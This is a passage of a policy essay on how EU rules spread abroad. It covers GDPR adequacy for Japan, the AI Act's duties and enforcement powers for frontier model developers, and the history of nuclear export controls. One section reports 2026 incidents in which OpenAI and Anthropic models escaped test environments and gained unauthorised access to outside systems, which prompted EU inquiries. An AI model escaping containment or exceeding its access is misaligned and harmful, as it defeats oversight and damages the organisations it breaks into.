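The GDPR also gives foreign governments a reason to change their laws. It restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can issue an adequacy decision if it finds that a country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies can then send data there without further safeguards. Many countries have wanted to meet the EU's standards to keep data flowing (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

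Companies can usually still transfer data to a country without an adequacy decision by signing standard contracts that the Commission has approved, though this takes time and leaves some legal risk. In the joining calculation, L therefore covers only that paperwork and risk, not the whole value of trade in data. The threat to restrict data transfers is also hard to carry out against a partner that European firms depend on. The EU's highest court struck down the Commission's arrangements for the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, largely because of American surveillance laws. Both times, companies kept transferring data under contracts while the EU and the United States negotiated a replacement.

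Japan had moved some way towards the European model before it negotiated. A 2015 reform of its privacy law set up an independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. In January 2017 the European Commission named Japan as a priority for talks. These ended successfully in July 2018, and the adequacy decision followed on 23 January 2019.

To close the remaining gaps, the Japanese regulator issued binding Supplementary Rules for data arriving from the EU. They made several changes:

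- Companies must treat information about a person's sex life, sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive.
- People can ask to see and correct data that a company intends to delete within six months, which Japanese law then exempted.
- A company that receives European data must record the purpose for which it was supplied and keep to it.
- Sending the data on to another country requires the person's consent or equivalent protection there.
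- Data counts as anonymous only if nobody can reverse the process.

Japan's government also gave written assurances about access to data by police and security agencies, and set up a way for Europeans to complain about such access through the regulator. In return, the EU recognised Japan's data protections. Japan recognised the EU's on the same day, so data could flow freely in both directions.

The Supplementary Rules did not extend the same protection to data collected in Japan. Like Amazon, the government kept a separate version for Europeans. This probably made agreement easier, because it kept C, the cost of compliance, low for Japanese firms that handled no European data. A reform that took effect in April 2022 ended the six-month exemption for everyone. The EU rule may have contributed to this change, but Japan reviews its privacy law regularly, and the order of events is not enough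 to tell whether legislators were following Europe or had reached the same view themselves.

### Power, protectionism or joint learning

Accounts differ on whether EU rules spread through agreement or pressure. In a speech, Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, presented their spread as evidence that other countries share European values. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, objects in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that this view hides the economic power behind many governments' decisions to copy EU law. Earlier in the same speech, however, Michel had attributed the EU's influence to its prosperity and economic power.

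Bradford accepts much of this point, describing foreign firms as reluctant and their governments as unenthusiastic, but rejects the charge of "regulatory imperialism". Bradford argues that the EU wrote most of these rules to build its own single market and that their effect abroad was largely a by-product. This defence fits earlier decades better than recent ones. Bradford notes that the Commission has come to see the external effect as a useful foreign policy tool, and the EU deliberately uses adequacy talks to try to influence other countries' laws.

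Others suspect protectionism, since EU competition cases have often targeted American technology companies, which could help European rivals. Bradford replies that the main winners have usually been other American companies, some of which had made the original complaints. That answers the charge for competition law but has little bearing on the cost of product and data rules. A Cato Institute review of Bradford's book faults EU policymakers for often adopting ambitious rules without first adding up the costs. Bradford's work aims to explain why strict rules spread, and leaves open whether they are worth having. The GDPR had at least one effect that EU lawmakers probably didn't want. Peukert and colleagues found that Google lost business in web technology after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, but its competitors lost more, so its market share grew.

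Crum questions the idea that one regulator sets rules for everyone else. The alternative is "experimentalist governance", in which several governments face the same problem without knowing what will work. Each chooses its own rules, watches what happens elsewhere and copies selectively. The EU learns from others as well as teaching them. Their laws may become more alike, or stay different where circumstances differ. Crum treats this and the Brussels effect as two points on a spectrum.

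Crum's case rests mainly on artificial intelligence, where regulators are unsure what the risks are. Privacy law was already well established when the EU wrote the GDPR, which Crum accepts as the most celebrated digital example of the Brussels effect. Bradford argues that market forces explain only part of the spread of EU rules. Governments also copy EU law because their citizens see it as legitimate, and because the EU offers technical help and detailed texts in many languages that a small administration can adapt. The EU also negotiates where market forces don't reach, but treaties are hard to agree and to enforce.

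Japan's case lies between the two views. The EU had leverage because it set the standard and could have refused recognition, but it accepted a Japanese law with a different structure, plus a short list of additions, and agreed to mutual recognition. Brazil's data protection law of 2020 and California's privacy law of 2018 are harder to place. Both drew on the GDPR, but California could not have expected an adequacy decision like Japan's, since the main obstacle for the United States was federal surveillance law. California's imitation must owe more to local politics and Europe's example than to any threat to its companies' access to European data.

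## The EU AI Act and the developers of frontier models

The EU's AI Act uses access to the EU market as leverage over AI companies, as earlier product rules did for makers of other goods. Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must follow the Act, even if the company is based elsewhere, and developers of the most capable models have extra safety duties. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

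Most of the leading American developers have stayed in the European market and promised to follow the safety rules. There is much less evidence that the Act has changed the models they offer elsewhere. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case against any of them.

### What developers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it works, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

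The Act calls frontier models "models with systemic risk". This group includes models above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add others. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be the deciding factor.

A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building such a model. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not require official approval before training or release, as some proposals for frontier AI would.

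Much of the detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind every provider. The European Commission (2025) offered signatories less paperwork and said its enforcement would focus on whether they kept to the code. A company can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses these advantages for that part of the law (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

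Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign.

| Position on the code | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a number of smaller companies |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the Commission's list | DeepSeek, Alibaba |

Meta said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules overreach. C in the joining calculation was probably low for the safety chapter, because the leading developers already had their own safety frameworks. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of European influence, since some of these companies might have done much the same without the Act.

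### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes talks between its AI Office and developers as the tool of first choice. Where talks are not enough, the Commission can now:

- demand information,
- demand access to a model in order to evaluate it,
- require the developer to reduce a risk,
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher,
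- restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets evaluators ask for a model's source code and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. They can have at least as much access as the developer's own employees, and can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they tested. The Commission can appoint outside experts, after considering whether they have recently worked for the developer. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

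For a company with many European customers, losing the market would be a much bigger penalty than the fine. If a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, the largest fine would cost it 3% of one year's turnover, while exclusion would cost it 20% every year. But exclusion would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model, so the developer may doubt that the Commission would impose it. A developer with few European customers has little to fear from either penalty, unless it wants to expand there later.

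### Bradford's conditions for frontier models

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) tested the Act against Bradford's five conditions when it was close to adoption. They expected a limited Brussels effect, mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, and for general-purpose models.

They expected most large providers to stay in the EU because of the size of its market, and none of the main American developers has left. The EU market is less attractive to a company that earns most of its money at home or gives its models away, as several Chinese developers do.

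The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain. Almada and Radu thought it fairly easy to show that the EU had enough, partly because the Act builds on decades of product safety law. That experience helps less with frontier models, which few people outside the companies know how to evaluate. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts now supports them, but the group is still small for checking several companies that release new models every few months.

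The Act meets the stringency condition, at least on paper. In February 2024, Almada and Radu listed its rules for models with systemic risk among the few areas where it was stricter than practice elsewhere. California and New York have since passed laws for frontier developers, but these centre on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. They do not give any regulator the Commission's power to inspect a model's weights and take it off the market.

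Developers also cannot easily escape the rules by moving. The Act covers a system whose output people use in the EU, even if the provider and its servers are elsewhere. A company can avoid some of the high-risk rules by declaring, without an authority's confirmation, that its product is not high-risk. It has much less freedom with a general-purpose model, because the computing threshold or the Commission determines whether the stricter duties apply.

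However, the Act regulates models that companies put on the market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. A developer could train a powerful model in the United States and use it only inside the company. Market access gives the EU little leverage over that model. How far the exemption extends is now the main legal question in the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Which duties stop at the border

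The remaining condition is that firms cannot cheaply divide their products by region. Developers train a large model once and offer it worldwide. Training another version for Europe would repeat one of their biggest expenses, so a rule that affects training changes the model for everyone. Almada and Radu add that smaller companies build their products on a few shared models, which makes separate European versions hard for them too. But a developer can do much of what the Act requires after training, and differently in each region.

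| Duty or decision | Can a developer limit it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Respecting copyright in the training data | Not without training another model |
| Protecting the model from theft | Hardly, because a thief could take a copy stored anywhere |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The results apply everywhere, but the developer can release the model elsewhere before it finishes the tests |
| Safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests | Yes, where the filters run separately from the model |
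| Release dates and product features | Yes |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes |

Testing is therefore the safety duty most likely to benefit people outside Europe. If European testing shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer knows that the model has this ability in every country. It might still add safeguards only in Europe, but it would have to explain that choice if anyone found out. Reports have a smaller effect abroad unless the AI Office shares them, though writing them may force a company to look into problems it would otherwise have ignored.

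Developers can try to withhold a model from the EU even if anyone can download it. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, which can process images as well as text, granted no rights to people or companies based in the EU. A licence can't stop someone in the EU from downloading a copy, but it deters companies that worry about being sued.

### Models that Europe got late or not at all

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

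The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The main legal obstacle was data protection, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Features that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text features.

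The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the legal text doesn't explain why the EU had more delays. The researchers point to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. So the GDPR, which had led some companies to offer privacy rights worldwide, also led some to keep AI products out of Europe.

The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release, but its data were unlikely to show such an effect. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the data end before the Commission could enforce them. Companies that did not yet expect penalties had little reason to hold a model back.

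Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK, although they offered a few models only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that the companies had become more commercial and regulators had clarified the rules. They also think American national security controls might now limit European access more than regulation does.

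In one of the EU's delays, Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that ranked highest on an index of AI capabilities at the time. But European software developers could build on the model from the same day as American ones. Anthropic needed only a different release plan for Europe, not a different model. This is strong evidence that developers can cheaply offer different services in different markets, but weaker evidence that they will keep doing so, because they lose customers with each delay.

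### Companies that mention the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation looked for the Act's influence in what companies publish about their use of AI. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that the foundation collected data on 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47% of those citing the Act were headquartered outside the EU. American companies made up 35% of this non-EU group, the largest share of any country.

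These percentages describe a small part of the sample. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those referred to the Act. Roughly 200 companies therefore referred to it, of which about 95 were outside the EU, including about 33 American companies. The foundation concluded that the effect was visible but "not yet broad-based".

Companies based outside the EU may also be following the Act because the law requires it. Hajdari's article first describes these companies as having no legal obligation, but later explains that the Act binds foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. An American bank with European customers may cite the Act because it has to comply. To find a Brussels effect, researchers would need to know whether the bank applies the same rules to its American customers.

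Citing a law is weak evidence of following it. Companies that mentioned the Act usually had an AI strategy and board oversight of AI, and the non-EU companies did better on both than the EU ones. Day-to-day checks were much rarer. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to carry out the reviews. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Similarly, many of the privacy policies that Frankenreiter studied after the GDPR added text without giving Americans new rights.

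The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* treats the foundation's results as a sign that the Act may become a global benchmark, but acknowledges that some American companies have responded to recent EU digital laws by changing only their European services. It argues that the real test is whether people can find out when a company is using AI on them and challenge a harmful result.

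### The 2022 forecast and the postponed rules

In August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that parts of it would probably spread through companies and through foreign laws. The results so far have been mixed.

| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will sell some EU-compliant high-risk systems abroad, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers | Too early to tell, because the EU has postponed these rules |
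| Developers of foundation models, on which others build products, may apply some EU requirements everywhere | Most leading developers signed the code, but there is little evidence of what they changed outside the EU because of it |
| Other governments will adopt some rules inspired by the EU | Partly correct, with South Korea a leading example |
| The United States is unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU | Correct so far, with no comprehensive federal AI law |

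Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in their forecast about high-risk systems and more cautious about the foundation models that have since become central to AI policy. They foresaw that lawmakers might add rules for foundation models, which the original proposal did not include, and lawmakers did so before passing the Act.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced on 29 June that member states had given final approval to a delay. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as toys and lifts. The date for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

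The Council presented the change as a way to simplify EU law and help European companies compete. Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* (2026) attributes it to delays in implementation. The bodies writing the technical standards missed their 2025 deadline, so companies would have had no agreed way to show that they complied. Many member states had not named the authorities to enforce the rules, and the Commission was late with its guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Almada and Radu had seen the EU's product safety system as a source of regulatory capacity, but part of it wasn't ready.

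The delay gives companies outside Europe a reason to wait before redesigning anything. They may also conclude that EU deadlines can move, which would weaken the effect of later deadlines.

### Laws in South Korea, Japan and elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and shares several features with the EU's law. It sets extra requirements for AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and lending, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. It also sets safety requirements for models above a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

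South Korea's penalties are much lower than the EU's. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million. Unlike the EU's law, the Korean law does not ban particular uses of AI outright, and it gives much more space to supporting the industry. South Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for several years, so the similarities don't prove that they were copying Europe.

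Japan went further in the other direction. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and use, asks companies to cooperate with the government and contains no fines. Japan had adjusted its data protection rules to win an adequacy decision from the EU, but the AI Act offers no equivalent reward. If a country passed an identical AI law, its developers would still have to satisfy the AI Office and would not gain easier entry. The EU can sign agreements that let foreign bodies carry out some product checks, but these would save companies only part of the cost. The lack of a reward like adequacy may be the biggest difference from the GDPR for governments deciding whether to copy the AI Act.

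The EU has also tried to spread its approach through a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated a convention on AI, with non-European governments such as the United States and Japan taking part as observers. Almada and Radu describe how EU governments instructed the Commission to push the draft towards the AI Act's approach of sorting systems by risk. The two scholars feared that this would weaken the treaty. The AI Act treats threats to fundamental rights much like defects in a product, but some harms to rights are hard to measure in that way, and other countries would copy this gap if they copied the Act.

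Diplo reports that many countries drafting AI laws have used the Act as evidence that comprehensive, binding rules are possible. It warns that the delays strengthen the case for lighter rules among governments that never wanted strict ones. The Act's influence as an example depends on whether it works in the EU, while its influence through market access lasts as long as companies want European customers.

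### Trade pressure from the United States

The American government has used access to its own market to resist EU technology rules. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported on 21 July that 25 members of Congress had asked President Trump to consider trade investigations. Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. According to *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026), Trump then announced an investigation into the EU's trade practices, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and claimed that the EU's penalties against American companies would be reversed.

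Penfrat (2026) quotes a POLITICO report that the United States again refused in October to lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the same law. The Commission passed the message on to the member states.

Both threats concerned competition rules, but the Commission also enforces the AI Act and Google is subject to it, so officials considering a large AI fine have reason to expect a similar response. That response could hurt European steelmakers, who have no part in the dispute. This matters for market-access leverage because, in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, retaliation makes it harder for a group of countries to keep a penalty in place.

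So far the threats have not stopped the Commission from acting, and it sent its first formal requests under the AI Act after Trump's announcement. It is harder to know whether the threats have led officials to ask for less or move more slowly. *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) argues that Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 hardened European attitudes towards Washington. It also notes that the two sides are gradually moving closer on the substance of AI governance, even as trust between them declines.

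### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission its first chance to use its new powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

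By early September the Commission had sent some developers its first formal requests, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission did not name the developers. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. A few days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation.

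Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Office asked, among other things, whether developers run their most advanced models in environments the models cannot break out of. It also asked about outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

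On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had attacked any organisation based in the EU.

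Several lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing, which the Act exempts. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument has some merit for a model the developer intends to sell, because the developer has to assess its risks and an escape from a test reveals one of them. It is weaker for a model the developer never meant to release.

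If the lawyers are right, a developer could keep its access to the European market while running its most dangerous experiments outside the Act. If the Commission's argument succeeds, EU rules would cover how a company in California tests its models before any European can use them. The Act would then cover more of the danger, but it would resemble the charge for airline emissions outside Europe, which the EU suspended after China and the United States resisted it.

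## Shared conditions on nuclear exports

The EU could write its AI Act alone because companies must follow it to sell to European customers. A country that sells nuclear technology has less freedom to set conditions alone. If it insists on inspections and another country sells a similar reactor without them, the buyer can choose the other seller. The stricter country then loses the sale and any influence over how the buyer uses the reactor.

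Exporting countries have tried to solve this problem by agreeing on common conditions, mainly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which first met in 1975 and now has 48 members. Since 1992 the group has expected nearly every buyer without nuclear weapons to let inspectors check all its nuclear activities. The conditions made the most dangerous technology much harder to buy. But members took 17 years to agree on the inspection rule, and in 2008 they exempted India, whose bomb test had led them to form the group.

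The two technologies that matter most are enrichment, which raises the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have civilian uses, but both can also produce the material for a bomb, which a country with only reactors cannot easily get. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Project safeguards cover only what a supplier has sold and the material it produces. Full-scope safeguards cover all of a country's nuclear material and facilities, including facilities it built itself.

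### How India played sellers against each other

When several countries sell the same thing, each knows it may lose the sale if it demands strict terms. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, treats this competition as a key reason why nuclear weapons spread faster in some periods than in others. Buyers get lower prices, better equipment and, most importantly, looser rules on how they use it. They also have many ways to make suppliers compete, since a buyer with ten possible suppliers can seek bids from 210 different groups of four.

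For two decades, India used competition between nuclear suppliers to seek better terms. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would not tell the Americans whether they had reached a deal with the Soviet Union, but later volunteered details of what Moscow could provide. They did the same with Western countries. France signed a cooperation agreement with India in 1951 and proposed a reactor that it would help to build and oversee. India let Britain know that others were interested, and in 1955 Britain supplied the design for a better reactor and left India with more control over it.

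India refused to put its imports under international safeguards and negotiated separate terms with each supplier. The United States and the Soviet Union both disliked the prospect of an Indian bomb, but each also wanted to make the sale, partly because it feared the other would be less careful. In the joining calculation, L was small for India because another seller was usually willing to supply it.

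In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water, and India had extracted it with the help of American reprocessing technology. These purchases gave India the means to build a bomb, but Gheorghe does not claim that they made India want one. China's 1964 test did more to create that desire.

### What France wanted in return for joining

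A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to William Burr's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014).

The existing rules had a large gap. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and can get help with civilian nuclear power. Some proposals for governing AI are modeled on this bargain. A committee of exporters that belonged to the treaty kept a list of goods that required inspection, but the list left out enrichment and reprocessing technology. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and was not on the committee. Two months before the Indian test, American officials had warned that other exporters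 might ignore the list if they expected France to undercut them.

France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. West Germany was negotiating a large sale to Brazil with safeguards that American officials thought were too loose.

In August 1974 Kissinger decided to approach the other exporters and chose a small, quiet meeting over a large public conference. By December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to come. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, and Japan was also unlikely to join without France. France was therefore holding up at least two other countries, much like the tipping point in the joining calculation.

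American officials noted that they had some leverage because France's civilian programme depended on highly enriched uranium from the United States. They also thought France had its own reasons to cooperate. It did not want more nuclear-armed neighbours, and new enrichment plants abroad would compete with those it was investing in. Kissinger won France over mainly by promising that the group would not force anything on it.

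| What worried France | What the group did |
|---|---|
| Other members might isolate it or press it to accept unwelcome policies | Made decisions only by consensus |
| New rules might apply to contracts it had already signed | Made no decision retroactive |
| Poorer countries might accuse it of joining a cartel against them | Kept meetings informal and confidential |
| Full-scope safeguards would impose obligations from a treaty it had refused to sign | Left them out, with a French promise only to consider them later |

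The seven founding members met in London in April 1975 and agreed on guidelines that November. French officials had predicted that the result would be the "least common denominator", and an American negotiator conceded that such talks usually ended that way.

The promise not to apply the rules retroactively protected some of the sales that had worried the United States. West Germany's deal with Brazil and France's with Pakistan stayed outside the guidelines, so American diplomats had to handle each one separately.

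The supplier countries had already had some success with South Korea, which began seeking the means to build a bomb after the United States announced in 1969 that its allies should do more for their own defence. France agreed to withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant if it was compensated. Canada threatened to withhold reactors, and the United States threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. Once France and Canada had sided with the United States, South Korea had no comparable supplier left, so L was far larger than it had been for India. American pressure on each government contributed much more to this outcome than the new guidelines did.

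### What the guidelines left out

The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978. They required buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives with what they bought. Suppliers would export items on a "trigger list" only under IAEA inspection and would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines had no legal force, and each government applied them through its own export laws.

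They also let a buyer run other facilities without inspection, because France and West Germany opposed full-scope safeguards. A plan to require suppliers to help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant they sold became a recommendation. The list did not cover dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

That last omission soon caused trouble. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that Pakistan needed to run enrichment centrifuges. France had by then backed out of its reprocessing deal with Pakistan, but Pakistan could still pursue enrichment, the other route to a bomb, by buying parts that were not on the list.

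The group expanded to 14 members in 1976, and most of them came to support full-scope safeguards. President Jimmy Carter's administration, which took office in 1977, pressed the remaining members to agree. France talked of withdrawing, saying the group had already achieved its purpose. The Americans persuaded it to stay, but members still disagreed over what to do next, and the group stopped meeting in 1978. The guidelines stayed in use, and the United States kept asking other members to block particular exports to countries such as Pakistan.

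### The American law of 1978

Without waiting for the other suppliers, the US Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. The requirement, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, took effect after a grace period of about two years. The act also directed the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that partners would need American consent before reprocessing US-supplied fuel.

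The European Community's nuclear agency, Euratom, refused to give the United States that veto. The law let the president waive the requirement, and presidents did so every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996. The chance that the United States would exclude its partners, p, was low because cutting off European reactors would have damaged alliances and driven customers away from American suppliers.

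India also refused. The United States had promised in the 1960s to fuel the Tarapur power station, which American companies built near Bombay. After the new law prevented further American supply, the two governments agreed in 1982 that France would provide the fuel. The station kept running, and India never accepted full-scope safeguards.

Romania avoided American conditions in the same way. Its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted the ability to make a bomb at short notice. Romania had been negotiating with an American company, General Atomics, for hot cells, shielded chambers where technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel. As the Carter administration tightened its terms, Romania broke off the talks. In 1978 it bought the cells from a French company, which charged much less and asked for less intrusive inspections, even though France belonged to the suppliers' group.

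But Romania bought no more nuclear technology from the West after that, because its leaders feared that suppliers would soon insist on full-scope safeguards. So although the pressure failed to stop that sale, it had some effect on what Romania thought it could buy in future.

Europe's joint enrichment projects began before the 1978 law, and before the United States stopped accepting new enrichment orders in 1974 because it had sold all its planned capacity. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuge enrichment together, which led to Urenco, and France formed the Eurodif consortium in 1973. These dates only partly support the argument, made by some critics of the American approach, that doubts about American fuel created Europe's enrichment industry.

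The Europeans wanted to avoid depending on a single foreign supplier, and American decisions in 1974 and 1978 gave other countries a reason to buy from Europe. By the time Congress passed its strict conditions, the United States was losing the near-monopoly that would have made those conditions hard to refuse.

### Iraq and the return of the suppliers' group

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The suppliers' group began meeting again that year. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, members met in Warsaw in 1992, adopted controls on 67 categories of dual-use goods and agreed to require full-scope safeguards. In 1993 they wrote the safeguards requirement into the guidelines as a condition of any significant new supply, with exceptions for contracts signed by 3 April 1992 and for supplies essential to the safety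 of existing plants.

The dual-use controls responded more directly to Iraq's case than the full-scope rule did. Iraq belonged to the NPT, so it had already accepted inspection of all its nuclear material, but it had hidden part of its programme from the inspectors and bought ordinary industrial goods that no supplier had to control. The full-scope rule mattered most for countries that stayed outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan. In 1997 the IAEA added a stronger form of inspection, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more kinds of sites and investigate signs of undeclared work.

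Several things had changed since the deadlock of 1978. Gheorghe emphasises that the United States, with no superpower rival left, could put much more pressure on the other suppliers. But the two main opponents had also changed their policies. Germany decided in 1990 to require full-scope safeguards for new exports, and France joined the NPT in 1992, so it no longer had reason to object that the rule would indirectly impose the treaty on it. All the exporters had also seen from Iraq's nuclear weapons programme what their companies' sales could lead to.

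### What China accepted in the 1990s

China was a possible rival supplier that had given Pakistan substantial help with its nuclear programme. It also wanted modern power reactors, which American companies could sell. The United States and China signed a cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress held up exports under it until the president could certify that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

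China joined the NPT in 1992. In 1996 it promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards. The following year it joined the treaty's exporters' committee, tightened its export controls and told the United States that it would not start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It also dropped a plan to sell Iran a plant to prepare uranium for enrichment. President Bill Clinton gave the certification in January 1998, the agreement took effect, and China joined the suppliers' group in 2004. The American company Westinghouse won a contract for four reactors in China in 2007.

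This is one of the clearer successes in using market access to recruit a rival. China made its promises before it received the benefit, and they covered what it sold to third countries as well as what it bought. Besides gaining American trade, China also wanted to repair its international standing after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

Recruitment had limits. Iran built the uranium plant itself from Chinese designs. China also kept supplying reactors to Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards, arguing that a deal made before it joined the group covered them. Gheorghe says these sales undermined one of the group's main rules. By then the United States had opened nuclear trade with China, so it could punish China only by withdrawing a benefit that Westinghouse also enjoyed.

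### The exception for India

On 6 September 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from the full-scope requirement. The United States had proposed the exemption as part of a wider partnership with India, and every member had to agree. India had promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, and it repeated its pledge not to test another bomb. It kept its other reactors and its weapons facilities closed to inspectors.

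Supporters could say that the old condition had failed for decades to bring India into the treaty, and that inspecting some reactors was better than inspecting none. Critics thought the exception rewarded a country for refusing the rules and waiting. In terms of the calculation, the group had cut C sharply for one large buyer, while smaller buyers that had already met the condition in full got nothing in return. Burr writes that the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

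After the exemption, France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India before the United States did, although American diplomats had done most of the work to win the exemption. Under a shared rule, a country that persuades its partners to relax the terms opens the market to their companies as well as its own.

India then tried to join the group. NTI records that China led the opposition in 2016 and insisted in 2019 that India sign the NPT first. Pakistan also applied in 2016, and China favours admitting it. The group's consensus rule, which reassured France in 1975, now lets a single member keep out a country that could itself sell enrichment or reprocessing technology.

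### Gheorghe's three periods

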